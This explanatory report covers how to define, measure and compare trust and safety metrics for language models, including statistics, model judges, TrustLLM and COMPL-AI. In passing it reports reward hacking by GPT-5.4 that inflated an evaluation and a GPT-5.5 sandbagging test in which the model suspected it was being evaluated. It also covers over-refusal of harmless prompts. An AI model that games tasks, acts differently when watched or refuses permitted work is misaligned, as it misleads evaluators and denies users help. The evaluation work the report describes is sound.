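# Designing a taxonomy of measurable trust and safety metrics for large language models

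## What a trust metric is and what a taxonomy of them must do

Trust and safety metrics for large language models are numerical measures of whether a model behaves in ways people can depend on. A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to generate text, and companies sell these models as chatbots, writing aids and agents that carry out tasks. Developers check the metrics before releasing a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators use them to judge whether a product meets its legal duties. A taxonomy of metrics is an ordered set of categories with a rule for what belongs in each. Its top-level categories, such as privacy or robustness, are called dimensions.

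An insurance company that answers customers' questions with a chatbot may want to know, before switching to a newer model, whether that model is more trustworthy. Trustworthiness is a construct, which means that people can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what the model does. The company therefore needs a metric, a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number. The rule includes the test items, the settings, the scorer and the statistic, because changing any of them can change the number. The scorer can be a person, a program that compares each answer with a key, or another language model, called a model judge. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a fixed scoring rule that evaluators run on many models.

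A metric has construct validity to the degree that its score reflects the construct and not something else. The research organization METR estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for the model GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The first figure was calculated correctly, but it combined the model's ability to do the tasks with its ability to exploit shortcuts.

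The system under test is whatever the evaluator tested, either the bare model or the model with its filters, instructions and tools. The model's name alone does not show which. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, advises evaluators to test both the complete system and the model inside it, because safeguards change the behaviour that users meet. Results also depend on the resources the system is given. OpenAI cites a British government test of hacking skills in which raising the text allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%. The insurer's chatbot has its own instructions and filter, so a published score for the bare model is at best indirect evidence about the chatbot.

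### Reliability, robustness, privacy and explainability

The most widely used official definitions in the United States come from the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organizations that build or use AI. Version 1.0 is still current, though NIST is revising it. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness with harmful bias managed. NIST takes its wording for several of these from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from two international standards bodies.

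That vocabulary defines reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" over a set period and under given conditions. A reliable language model does the required task every time it receives it, throughout the period of use and under the conditions it was deployed for. Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". In practice, evaluators look at how far a model's performance drops when the wording, subject or user changes, including when the user is an attacker. NIST adds that a robust system should also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings, which the ISO wording does not require.

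NIST defines privacy and explainability in its own words. Privacy covers the norms and practices that protect human autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting observation or giving people control over what others learn about them. A narrower definition is workable for a language model, which protects privacy to the extent that it neither discloses nor infers information about people that they have not agreed to share. In NIST's usage, explainability concerns a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, while interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. NIST's wording does not require the representation to be accurate, but a metric must, because otherwise a fluent but invented explanation would score well. The working definition of explainability here is therefore the degree to which an account of how a model reached an answer matches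 the process that produced the answer.

These definitions overlap. Reliability and robustness differ only in the conditions they refer to, and someone has to decide which conditions are expected. When one of the insurer's customers misspells a word, a wrong answer is a failure of reliability if the company lists misspelling among the normal conditions of use, and a failure of robustness if it does not. Privacy overlaps with both. Suppose a customer uses a jailbreak, an input written to make a model give an answer its safeguards should prevent, to obtain another customer's medical history. That is a loss of privacy and a failure of robustness, and under NIST's list it is also a breach of security. The properties can also conflict. NIST notes that there can be tradeoffs between interpretability and privacy, and that techniques for protecting privacy can lower accuracy where data are sparse.

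### Dependable models and repeatable tests

In measurement theory, "reliability" also describes a test, which is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated on the same object. To avoid confusing the two senses, it is better to use "repeatability" for the test and "reliability" for the model's behaviour. An evaluator who asks an erratic model every question fifty times may get almost the same average each month, so the measurement is repeatable even though the model is unreliable. A steady model can get a different score every month if the evaluator keeps changing the judge.

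NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report of February 2026, shows that models can have the same average accuracy on two tasks but be less consistent on one of them. It analyzes the results of 22 models on three benchmarks and separates the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from one benchmark, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical statements are valid. The models were more likely to get the same logic problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, while their results on the table problems varied more from question to question. A user who needs the same answer every time therefore needs a measure of reliability as well as accuracy.

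### The record that makes a metric repeatable

To repeat a metric, another evaluator needs a description of everything that might change the number. Several bodies have written guidance on what that description should contain. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, written mainly for technical staff who run tests but also meant to inform procurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies including those of the United States, the European Union and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?* to a companion series. *STREAM* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological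 risk, draws on consultation with 23 experts and includes a three-page template.

The recommendations are similar enough to combine into eight fields. The record below fills them in for a made-up metric that the insurer might use on its current chatbot.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | Refusal to help customers make fraudulent claims, in ordinary chat. Excludes jailbreaks and excludes over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests that look harmful |
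| System under test | Older model with the company's instructions and content filter, no tools, through the supplier's own service |
| Items | 200 requests in English, written separately by claims staff; private set, version 1.0 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, as in live use; one answer per request; 800-token limit |
| Scorer | Model judge, with its version, prompt and grading guide on file; agrees with human raters on 94 of 100 answers |
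| Statistic | Percentage of the 200 requests that the chatbot declines |
| Uncertainty | Score 80%; standard error 2.8 percentage points; 95% interval 74.5% to 85.5% |
| Checkpoint and date | Weights of March 3, 2026; test run on September 14, 2026 |

Some entries that look minor can affect the result. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and the International Network warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests together. The same model can have different abilities at two providers if one stores the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, at lower precision. A checkpoint is one fixed set of those weights, as released on a given date. The wording of the items also matters because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, small changes in a prompt can produce large changes in a score.

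The record also shows what a comparison must hold fixed. OpenAI asks that a controlled comparison of two systems use the same tasks, scoring and budget, along with either one shared harness (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models with the new setup. The International Network says that graders and criteria should always match, but that prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. The insurer instead wants to know how the chatbot will behave under the company's own instructions, so those instructions should stay the same. A prompt tuned to maximize refusals would make both models look better than they would in use.

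The guidance fits trust metrics less well than it fits tests of skill. The International Network deals largely with capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and leaves out tests of safeguards and of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test propensities. Refusing to assist fraud depends partly on propensity and partly on safeguards. The eight fields still apply to it, but validity is under greater threat because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with customers. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. In 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being evaluated. The model still answered correctly, but the answers alone don't show how much the suspicion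 mattered.

Full disclosure also has a drawback, because public test items can enter the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. ISED proposes that evaluators keep back a large part of each test set, describe how they built it, and share sensitive details only with parties who need them. The insurer's private set of 200 requests is sensible by that standard, but an outsider who doubts the 80% cannot rerun the test without the company's help.

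### How large a difference has to be

Suppose the older model declines 160 of the 200 requests. A different 200 requests of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error describes the usual size of that variation. For a share p of n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points (pp, the unit of a difference between two percentages). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. ISED gives an example with a smaller sample, where 83 correct answers out of 100 produce an interval from 74% to 89%.

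If the company tests the newer model on another 200 requests, each model's score has a standard error of about 2.8 pp. The errors are independent, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²) = 4.0 pp. The newer model would have to score roughly 8 pp higher or lower (1.96 × 4.0) for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Halving that threshold requires four times as many items, or 800 for each model. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, and 200 requests made by rewording twenty originals provide less information than 200 independent requests.

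Testing both models on the same 200 requests is usually a cheaper remedy, because a hard set is then hard for both. The comparison then depends on the number of requests on which the models differ. Suppose the newer model declines 170, or 85%. Both models decline 156 requests and both comply with 26, while the newer one alone declines b = 14 and the older one alone declines c = 4. The difference is (b − c)/n = 5 pp, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 2.1 pp. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 pp, so the improvement is distinguishable from chance. With separate sets of requests, the same 5 pp difference would have had a standard error of 3.8 pp and would not have been distinguishable from chance. The gain depends on the two models failing on similar requests. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 58 requests instead of 18, and the shared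 set would have brought no benefit.

Even a paired comparison can leave a small gap unconvincing. ISED warns against reading much into a score of 87 against 83 on a hundred questions. In the most favourable case, the better model correctly answers everything the other does and four questions more, so the two differ on only four questions. Four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. Near the top of the scale, there may be no room for a convincing gap. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item, so that it no longer distinguishes between them.

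Evaluators also choose what the score describes. The NIST statistical report separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula above suits generalized accuracy. It gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed. Let σ² be the variance between questions, τ² the variance between repeated answers to one question, n the number of questions, and k the number of answers per question. The squared standard error is then (σ² + τ²/k)/n for generalized accuracy and τ²/(kn) for benchmark accuracy. If σ² is 0.10 and τ² is 0.06, collecting ten answers per question instead of one on 200 items cuts the standard error of benchmark accuracy from 1.7 to 0.5 pp, but that of generalized accuracy only from 2.8 to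 2.3 pp. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence that they differ beyond it is weak. The insurer cares about requests that customers have not yet written, so its target is generalized accuracy, and money spent on new requests will improve that estimate more than money spent on repeated answers.

### What an error-prone judge does to a score

More items reduce sampling error but don't correct a judge's systematic mistakes. ISED gives the example of a model judge that counts refusals and can misclassify them, biasing the result in one direction.

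The resulting bias can be estimated from the insurer's check of 100 answers, in which human raters found 80 refusals and 20 answers that helped with the fraud. The judge correctly labeled 76 of the 80 refusals (95%) and mislabeled 2 of the 20 helpful answers (10%) as refusals. If a model truly refuses a share t of requests, the refusal rate reported by this judge should be about 0.95t + 0.10(1 − t). Solving for t converts the reported 80% into a true rate of about 82%. This correction is uncertain because the 10% comes from only 20 answers, and the judge's real error rate on such answers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. The problem is worse for safer models, which produce fewer failures on which to check the judge.

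If the judge made the same mistakes on both models, it would mostly shrink the gap between them, but different mistakes can create a gap that doesn't exist. For example, the newer model might decline politely and suggest a lawful alternative, and the judge might recognize only 85% of such answers as refusals. Two models that both truly decline 82% of requests would then score about 80% and 72%, and adding more items would not remove this apparent loss of 8 pp. Evaluators therefore have to check the judge's agreement with people separately on each model's answers. The International Network recommends validating the judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges, or statistical methods that use a small set of human grades to correct a large set of automatic ones.

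### What a taxonomy has to do

The insurer needs a taxonomy as well as sound metrics, because a taxonomy is supposed to show which metrics bear on the same property and which properties have no metric yet. Its categories are usually expected to cover the whole field without overlapping, and each needs a rule for what belongs in it. These requirements are all hard to meet when the categories are trust properties.

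The earlier example of a medical history leaked through a jailbreak shows the problem with overlapping categories. If a test built on such attacks counts under both privacy and robustness, one weakness lowers both scores and looks like two. NIST's diagram puts "valid and reliable" underneath the other characteristics as their base and runs "accountable and transparent" alongside all of them, and its text says that the characteristics influence each other. That is a reasonable picture of how the properties relate, but a poor way to sort metrics. Whether scores in different categories actually move separately has to be tested statistically, because it can't be determined from the wording of the categories.

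Coverage is difficult because the field has no agreed boundaries. Competing lists name different dimensions, and NIST says that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. One response is to let each organization start from its own needs, as NIST did in a draft of August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method for building custom assessments. With this approach, two organizations' results may no longer be comparable. A list can also look complete while some of its categories contain no metrics. Accountability, for example, depends partly on how a company conducts itself, which no set of prompts can measure. The International Network notes a related problem, that automated testing tends to favor constructs that a machine can score easily. Refusals are easy to count, so a taxonomy based on existing benchmarks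 will probably include many refusal metrics.

The wording of the definitions makes it hard to set rules for which metrics belong in each category. "As required" and "given conditions" mean nothing until someone states the requirement and the conditions, so a metric may belong under reliability for one user and under robustness for another. Names don't settle the question either, because one "robustness" score may count correct answers to misspelt questions while another counts refusals under attack, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. A usable rule has to rely on what an evaluator can inspect, which is the construct, the items and the scorer in the record, and not on the benchmark's title.

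Even a taxonomy that met all these demands would not justify combining its metrics into a single score. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, but in an average, a high score for privacy can make up for a low one for safety. If the insurer's newer model declines more fraudulent requests but also reveals more about other customers, adding the two results would hide the increased disclosure, which the company most needs to know about before it switches.

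## TrustLLM: a taxonomy built from principles

An evaluator can build a taxonomy by deciding what trustworthiness consists of and then finding tests for each part. In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for language models. They derived eight principles from published research, built a benchmark for six of them, and ran it on 16 models. The study gives enough detail to trace a principle to a single question and its score.

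### From a literature review to eight principles

The team searched academic databases for papers from the previous five years, using keywords such as "LLM" and "trustworthiness". Two researchers independently judged whether each paper was relevant and sound. The team then labeled and grouped the themes in the selected papers. Sun and colleagues reported 500 papers in January 2024 and 600 in a revision that March, but the eight principles stayed the same.

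TrustLLM defines truthfulness as representing information, facts and results accurately. Safety means avoiding unsafe or illegal output and keeping the conversation healthy, and fairness means treating all users and groups equitably. The definitions of robustness and privacy follow NIST's wording almost exactly. Machine ethics concerns the moral behaviour of AI systems. Transparency is the extent to which a system's users can get information about it and its outputs, and accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to an authority. TrustLLM excludes utility, meaning how well a model does ordinary language tasks.

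Some of these definitions give little help in deciding which tests belong where. The summary table defines fairness as "the quality or state of being fair". The team thought machine ethics was nearly impossible to define without a comprehensive ethical theory, so it divided the topic into parts instead. The method also limits the list to topics researchers have written about. Reliability, in the sense of doing a required task every time, is not one of the eight, although the insurer choosing a chatbot would probably put it near the top.

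### Why two principles have no score

The taxonomy includes transparency and accountability, but the benchmark omits them because Sun and colleagues found them too difficult to benchmark. The amount of transparency needed varies by situation, and the usefulness of a disclosure depends on who wants the information and why. A buyer, an auditor and a patient may need different documents about the same model. The team also treated explaining a model's decisions as part of transparency, so the benchmark does not test explainability.

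TrustLLM discusses accountability through four barriers to it that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. So many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to say who is responsible for a fault. Bugs are treated as inevitable, people blame the computer for their own mistakes, and companies claim ownership of a system while disclaiming liability for it. All four barriers concern people and institutions, so although an evaluator could check whether a developer has published a complaints procedure, that would measure the developer rather than the model.

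Naming the two principles is still useful because it shows readers that neither has a metric, whereas a list of only the six measured dimensions would look complete.

### From six dimensions to thirty datasets

TrustLLM divides its six measured dimensions into 18 subcategories. Truthfulness, for example, covers misinformation, hallucination (invented content), sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please) and the correction of false statements in a user's question. The subcategories are divided into 27 tasks, which draw on 30 datasets. The team made five of the datasets and often used only a small part of the 25 existing ones, such as 100 of the 28,000 questions in a set on common sense.

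At least one TrustLLM category, robustness, has test items that don't fit its definition. Sun and colleagues put malicious attacks under safety and reserve robustness for ordinary use, such as typing errors and unfamiliar subjects. But they measure resistance to "natural noise" with AdvGLUE, a dataset designed to test models against adversarial attacks. A low score could therefore reflect weakness against deliberate manipulation, which their definition of robustness excludes.

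Nine of TrustLLM's 27 tasks use the model's refusal rate as a metric, and they span every measured dimension except truthfulness. In eight of them, a higher refusal rate counts as better. The ninth uses harmless requests to test for over-refusal. A model trained to refuse readily can therefore score better on safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics at once, and the five improvements would look like independent evidence.

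Whether refusal is correct can also depend on the system being tested. One robustness task consists of requests that the models of 2023 could not fulfil, such as finding a recent social media post or giving the current time. The team counted refusal as success because a model that answered would have had to make something up. A chatbot with a clock and a search tool should answer these requests, but it would lose points for doing so.

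### One email address and its score

TrustLLM divides privacy into awareness, which is whether a model recognizes sensitive requests, and leakage, which is whether it discloses private information from its training data. It tests leakage with a public collection of emails by employees of Enron, an American energy company. In a test item, the model must complete the sentence "the email address of [name] is" for a named employee, and the correct answer is that employee's real address.

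The team used four wordings of this prompt, each with and without examples. The version with examples begins with five real pairs of names and addresses belonging to other people. The dataset contributes 400 items, or 50 for each of the eight combinations if they are evenly divided. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with an even split.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. Total disclosure is the share for which it gives the correct address, and conditional disclosure is the same share among the prompts it did not decline. When the prompt included five examples and imitated the header of a forwarded message, GPT-4 declined 3 of 50 names (6%), gave the correct address for 34 (68%) and gave another answer for 13. Its conditional disclosure was therefore 34/47, or 72%. With so few names, the 95% interval for total disclosure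 runs from about 55% to 81%.

Without the examples, GPT-4 refused none of these prompts and disclosed no correct address. The increase from 0% to 68% has at least two possible explanations. The examples may have helped the model retrieve addresses it had memorized, or they may have shown it a pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, that it could use to guess them. The difference may not matter to someone whose address is exposed, but only retrieval is evidence of what the model retained from its training data.

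The three metrics can also rank models differently. Oasst-12b, a small open model, refused only 6% of the plainest prompts without examples but disclosed nothing, so its refusal rate looks poor and its disclosure rate looks perfect. When the prompts included examples and were worded differently, it refused 96% of them, but its conditional disclosure was 100% because it gave only two answers and both were correct.

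In one of the other privacy tasks, the model acts as a database manager holding invented personal details, and an outsider asks for someone's bank account number or home address. The model should refuse all 280 requests. Meta's three Llama 2 models did, but the task doesn't test whether they would also refuse customers asking for their own details.

### What the sixteen models did

The models date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. They include GPT-4, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2, Baidu's ERNIE and various open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Proprietary models generally did better than open-weight ones, though Llama 2 matched or beat them on many tasks. The drawback was that the smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of harmless prompts.

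The spread between models varied widely by task. When Sun and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with stereotyped sentences, agreement ranged from 0.5% for the middle-sized Llama 2 to 72% for Oasst-12b. Recognizing a stereotype was harder, and even GPT-4 classified only about 65% of sentences correctly. On a third stereotype task, which used loaded questions from users, half of the models refused every time. That task was already saturated in 2024 and could not have distinguished newer versions of those models.

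TrustLLM's successors have changed the test material more than the list of dimensions. In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy of models that accept images, and found that even an irrelevant picture could make a model more likely to disclose private information. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced TrustGen, which generates new test cases and varies their wording instead of relying on a fixed set. This makes it harder for a model to score well because it saw the items in training. However, scores from different dates may rest on different questions, so evaluators have to keep the generated items to make a fair comparison.

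### The same behaviour in different categories

Other groups that started from principles arrived at different lists. *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a survey from ByteDance, divides trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 subcategories, and reports measurements for eight of the subcategories. The benchmark DecodingTrust (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has eight perspectives, three of which are kinds of robustness. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a catalogue of tools and metrics for putting its five AI principles into practice. The table shows where each scheme places the same subjects, and a dash means the scheme has no category for that subject.

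| Subject | TrustLLM | Liu and colleagues | DecodingTrust | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or invented statements | Truthfulness | Reliability | – | – |
| Toxic language | Safety | Social norms | Toxicity | Robustness, security and safety |
| Help with propaganda or hacking | Safety | Resistance to misuse | – | Robustness, security and safety |
| Attacks through the prompt | Safety | Robustness | Adversarial robustness; robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Robustness, security and safety |
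| Unfamiliar inputs | Robustness | Robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness | Robustness, security and safety |
| Bias | Fairness | Fairness | Stereotype bias; fairness | Human rights and democratic values |
| Disclosure of personal information | Privacy | Safety | Privacy | Human rights and democratic values |
| Moral judgement | Machine ethics | – | Machine ethics | – |
| Explaining outputs | Transparency (not measured) | Explainability and reasoning | – | Transparency and explainability |
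| Answering for harm | Accountability (not measured) | – | – | Accountability |
| Benefit to society and the environment | – | – | – | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

TrustLLM and DecodingTrust classify revealing someone's address as a privacy failure. Liu and colleagues put the same behaviour under safety, as "privacy violation", alongside violence and adult content. The OECD's wording groups privacy with fairness, among human rights. Each placement is defensible, but they produce different scores. Suppose a model scores 95 on each of five safety subcategories and 50 on privacy violation. From the same results, an evaluator who averages all six reports a safety score of 87.5, while one who treats privacy separately reports 95.

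Liu and colleagues also place repeating personal details from training data under safety, and repeating a copyrighted passage under resistance to misuse. This division suits lawyers, because the two behaviours harm different people and fall under different laws. But the behaviours may have the same cause, so an engineer trying to stop a model from reproducing its training data might prefer one category for both.

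Frameworks also disagree about what counts as part of trustworthiness. HELM, an earlier benchmark from Stanford, has seven metrics, which *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) lists as accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. These include efficiency but not privacy. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) collected 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness from the literature and concluded that research had moved from abstract principles to taxonomies that are also abstract.

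### Sorting the tests that already exist

The alternative is to begin with existing tests and group them. *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), a discussion draft from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, does this in part. It combines a survey of published tests with a view of what an organization would need to know before deploying a model. Its five categories are general capabilities, performance in specific fields such as medicine, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses. The catalogue also separates the method of testing, such as a fixed benchmark or a human attacker, from the method of scoring, which is useful because one category can contain several of each.

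The draft explicitly allows a test to belong to more than one category. Its example is a test of whether a model produces adult content, which fits under both safety and undesirable uses. Factuality overlaps less obviously, since the catalogue files it under general capabilities but also includes it among five attributes to test for a minimum level of safety and trustworthiness. An organization that looked only under the safety heading would miss a test the foundation recommends.

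The AI Alliance, a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations, went further in sorting metrics by test. Its taxonomy lists dozens of benchmarks under headings such as reasoning tasks and dialogue. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, appears under commonsense reasoning, logical deduction and story generation, with a different description each time. Averaging scores by heading would count its result three times.

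Errors in the descriptions are more serious. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The draft lists it under reading comprehension and describes it as a test of document processing. This hides the test from anyone looking for hazards. It would also make a high score look like skill in handling documents when it should be a warning. The AI Alliance calls the taxonomy a "very rough and incomplete draft", so these entries are weak evidence of what a finished version would contain.

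If a taxonomy is made by sorting existing tests, every category contains something an evaluator can run, but the taxonomy omits any property nobody has tested. Building from principles, as TrustLLM does, is closer to this approach in practice than it sounds, since 25 of TrustLLM's 30 datasets came from earlier work.

### Do trust scores add anything to capability scores?

Sun and colleagues found that trustworthiness and utility were positively related, especially on particular tasks, and that their trust rankings often resembled rankings of general ability. GPT-4, for instance, was strong at understanding language and also good at recognizing stereotypes. The conference version, *Position* (2024), describes this as a relation between trustworthiness and capability. The findings give some support to the objection that a buyer could just consult a capability ranking, which would be enough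 if more capable models always scored better on trust.

The published tables allow a rough check. The team measured each model's accuracy on four ordinary language tasks before altering the text, and the average can stand in for capability. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the order of the 16 models on that average with their order on a trust task. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. With signs arranged so that a positive value means that more capable models look more trustworthy, the results are:

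| Trust task | Dimension | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the emotion of a person in a story | Machine ethics | 0.82 |
| Recognizing stereotypes | Fairness | 0.66 |
| Refusing outsiders' requests for personal details | Privacy | −0.02 |
| Not disclosing Enron addresses, with five examples | Privacy | −0.39 |

With only 16 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.5 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. The positive relation is therefore clear for the two tasks that require understanding, but absent or possibly reversed for the two privacy tasks. PaLM 2 affects the third result because the team had removed its safety restrictions and it refused only 9% of the requests. Without PaLM 2, the correlation is 0.17, which is still weak.

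Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied the question systematically in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They standardized many models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks and combined them into a single capability measure for each model, cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is model i's standardized score on benchmark j. They chose the weights wⱼ by principal component analysis, which makes the combined measure vary as much as possible between models. They then correlated this measure with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

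Many of the correlations with capability were high. Scores rose strongly with capability on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. TrustLLM uses both benchmarks. Scores on bias tests were less closely correlated with capability. On WMDP, the correlation was negative because more capable models have more dangerous knowledge.

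Even for a single construct, the result depended on the choice of statistic. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure, the Brier score, followed capability closely, while a direct measure of calibration error did not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score.

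One reply to the objection is that capability is part of being trustworthy. The insurer's customers are better off with a chatbot that knows the policy terms, whatever the cause. This is a good reason to measure truthfulness, but not to present a higher score as the result of safety work. A second reply is that a correlation over a wide range of models is little help in choosing between two similar ones. A rank correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in rank unexplained (1 − 0.66² = 0.56), and a buyer choosing between models of equal ability needs to know about that part. Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence that training for good behaviour matters. They tested GPT-3 with and without alignment training, along with other models, and found that the more aligned models were generally more trustworthy, though the benefit varied by category.

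Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability, which would let a buyer see how much information a safety score adds beyond capability. But a metric with a low correlation can still be invalid. TrustLLM tests fairness partly by asking models to predict people's salaries and checking statistically whether the predictions depend on sex or race. Oasst-12b, one of the weakest models, had the best result. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may have been guessing almost at random, in which case its predictions would be unrelated to anything about the person, including sex and race.

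## COMPL-AI: turning the EU AI Act into tests

TrustLLM's researchers and other groups chose different sets of principles. An evaluator can instead start from a law, which gives a list that legislators have already settled. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that supply or use AI, with stricter duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in education or critical infrastructure. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) translates the Act into tests for language models. The team came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, and its work has no official standing.

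### What the Act says about measurement

Article 15 is the part of the Act that deals most directly with measurement. Its current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

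The article doesn't specify any tests or numerical thresholds. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must state its accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to do the same for robustness. It leaves the methods to others and requires the European Commission to encourage them to develop benchmarks. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests involving metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for weights and measures.

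### From principles to benchmarks

Guldimann and colleagues took their top-level categories from another recital, which lists principles for trustworthy AI. They used six: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; and social and environmental well-being. They left out a seventh, accountability, because the Act mentions it without defining it.

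The team then restated each duty in the Act that could apply to a language model as a property that researchers already study. This produced 18 technical requirements, each labeled with the kinds of system it covers so that a company can pick out its own duties. The principle of human agency and oversight produced no requirements, because it concerns how people control a whole system and the team tested only the models.

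The last step was to find benchmarks for the requirements. Twelve have at least one, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Four others, such as environmental impact, need a form or a summary of other results. The remaining two, explainability and corrigibility, have no test.

### From Article 15 to a score of 0.90

One of the 18 requirements is "robustness and predictability". Guldimann and colleagues derived it from Article 15 and from Article 55, which requires adversarial testing of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. They measured it with five tests, and the table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, along with the range across all models tested.

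| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU robustness | Answer 500 general-knowledge questions after changes such as typing errors or dialect | 1.00 | Not run | 0.94–1.00 |
| BoolQ contrast set | Answer a yes-no question after seeing a similar one with the opposite answer | 0.87 | Not run | 0.25–0.87 |
| IMDB contrast set | Judge the sentiment of a text edited to reverse it | 0.99 | Not run | 0.12–0.99 |
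| Monotonicity checks | Forecast a quantity that cannot fall, such as a world record, for five dates | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Self-check consistency | Describe a topic without contradicting itself | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67–0.87 |

GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.90. Averaging that with its 0.77 for resistance to cyberattack gives 0.83 for technical robustness and safety. Its overall score is 0.84, the average of the five principles that have scores.

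The connection to the law is weakest at the start. Article 15 says that a provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. These belong to the system around the model, but the 0.90 describes only the model. A company with a fragile model might therefore satisfy the article because it has a good backup, and a steadier model might not be enough without one.

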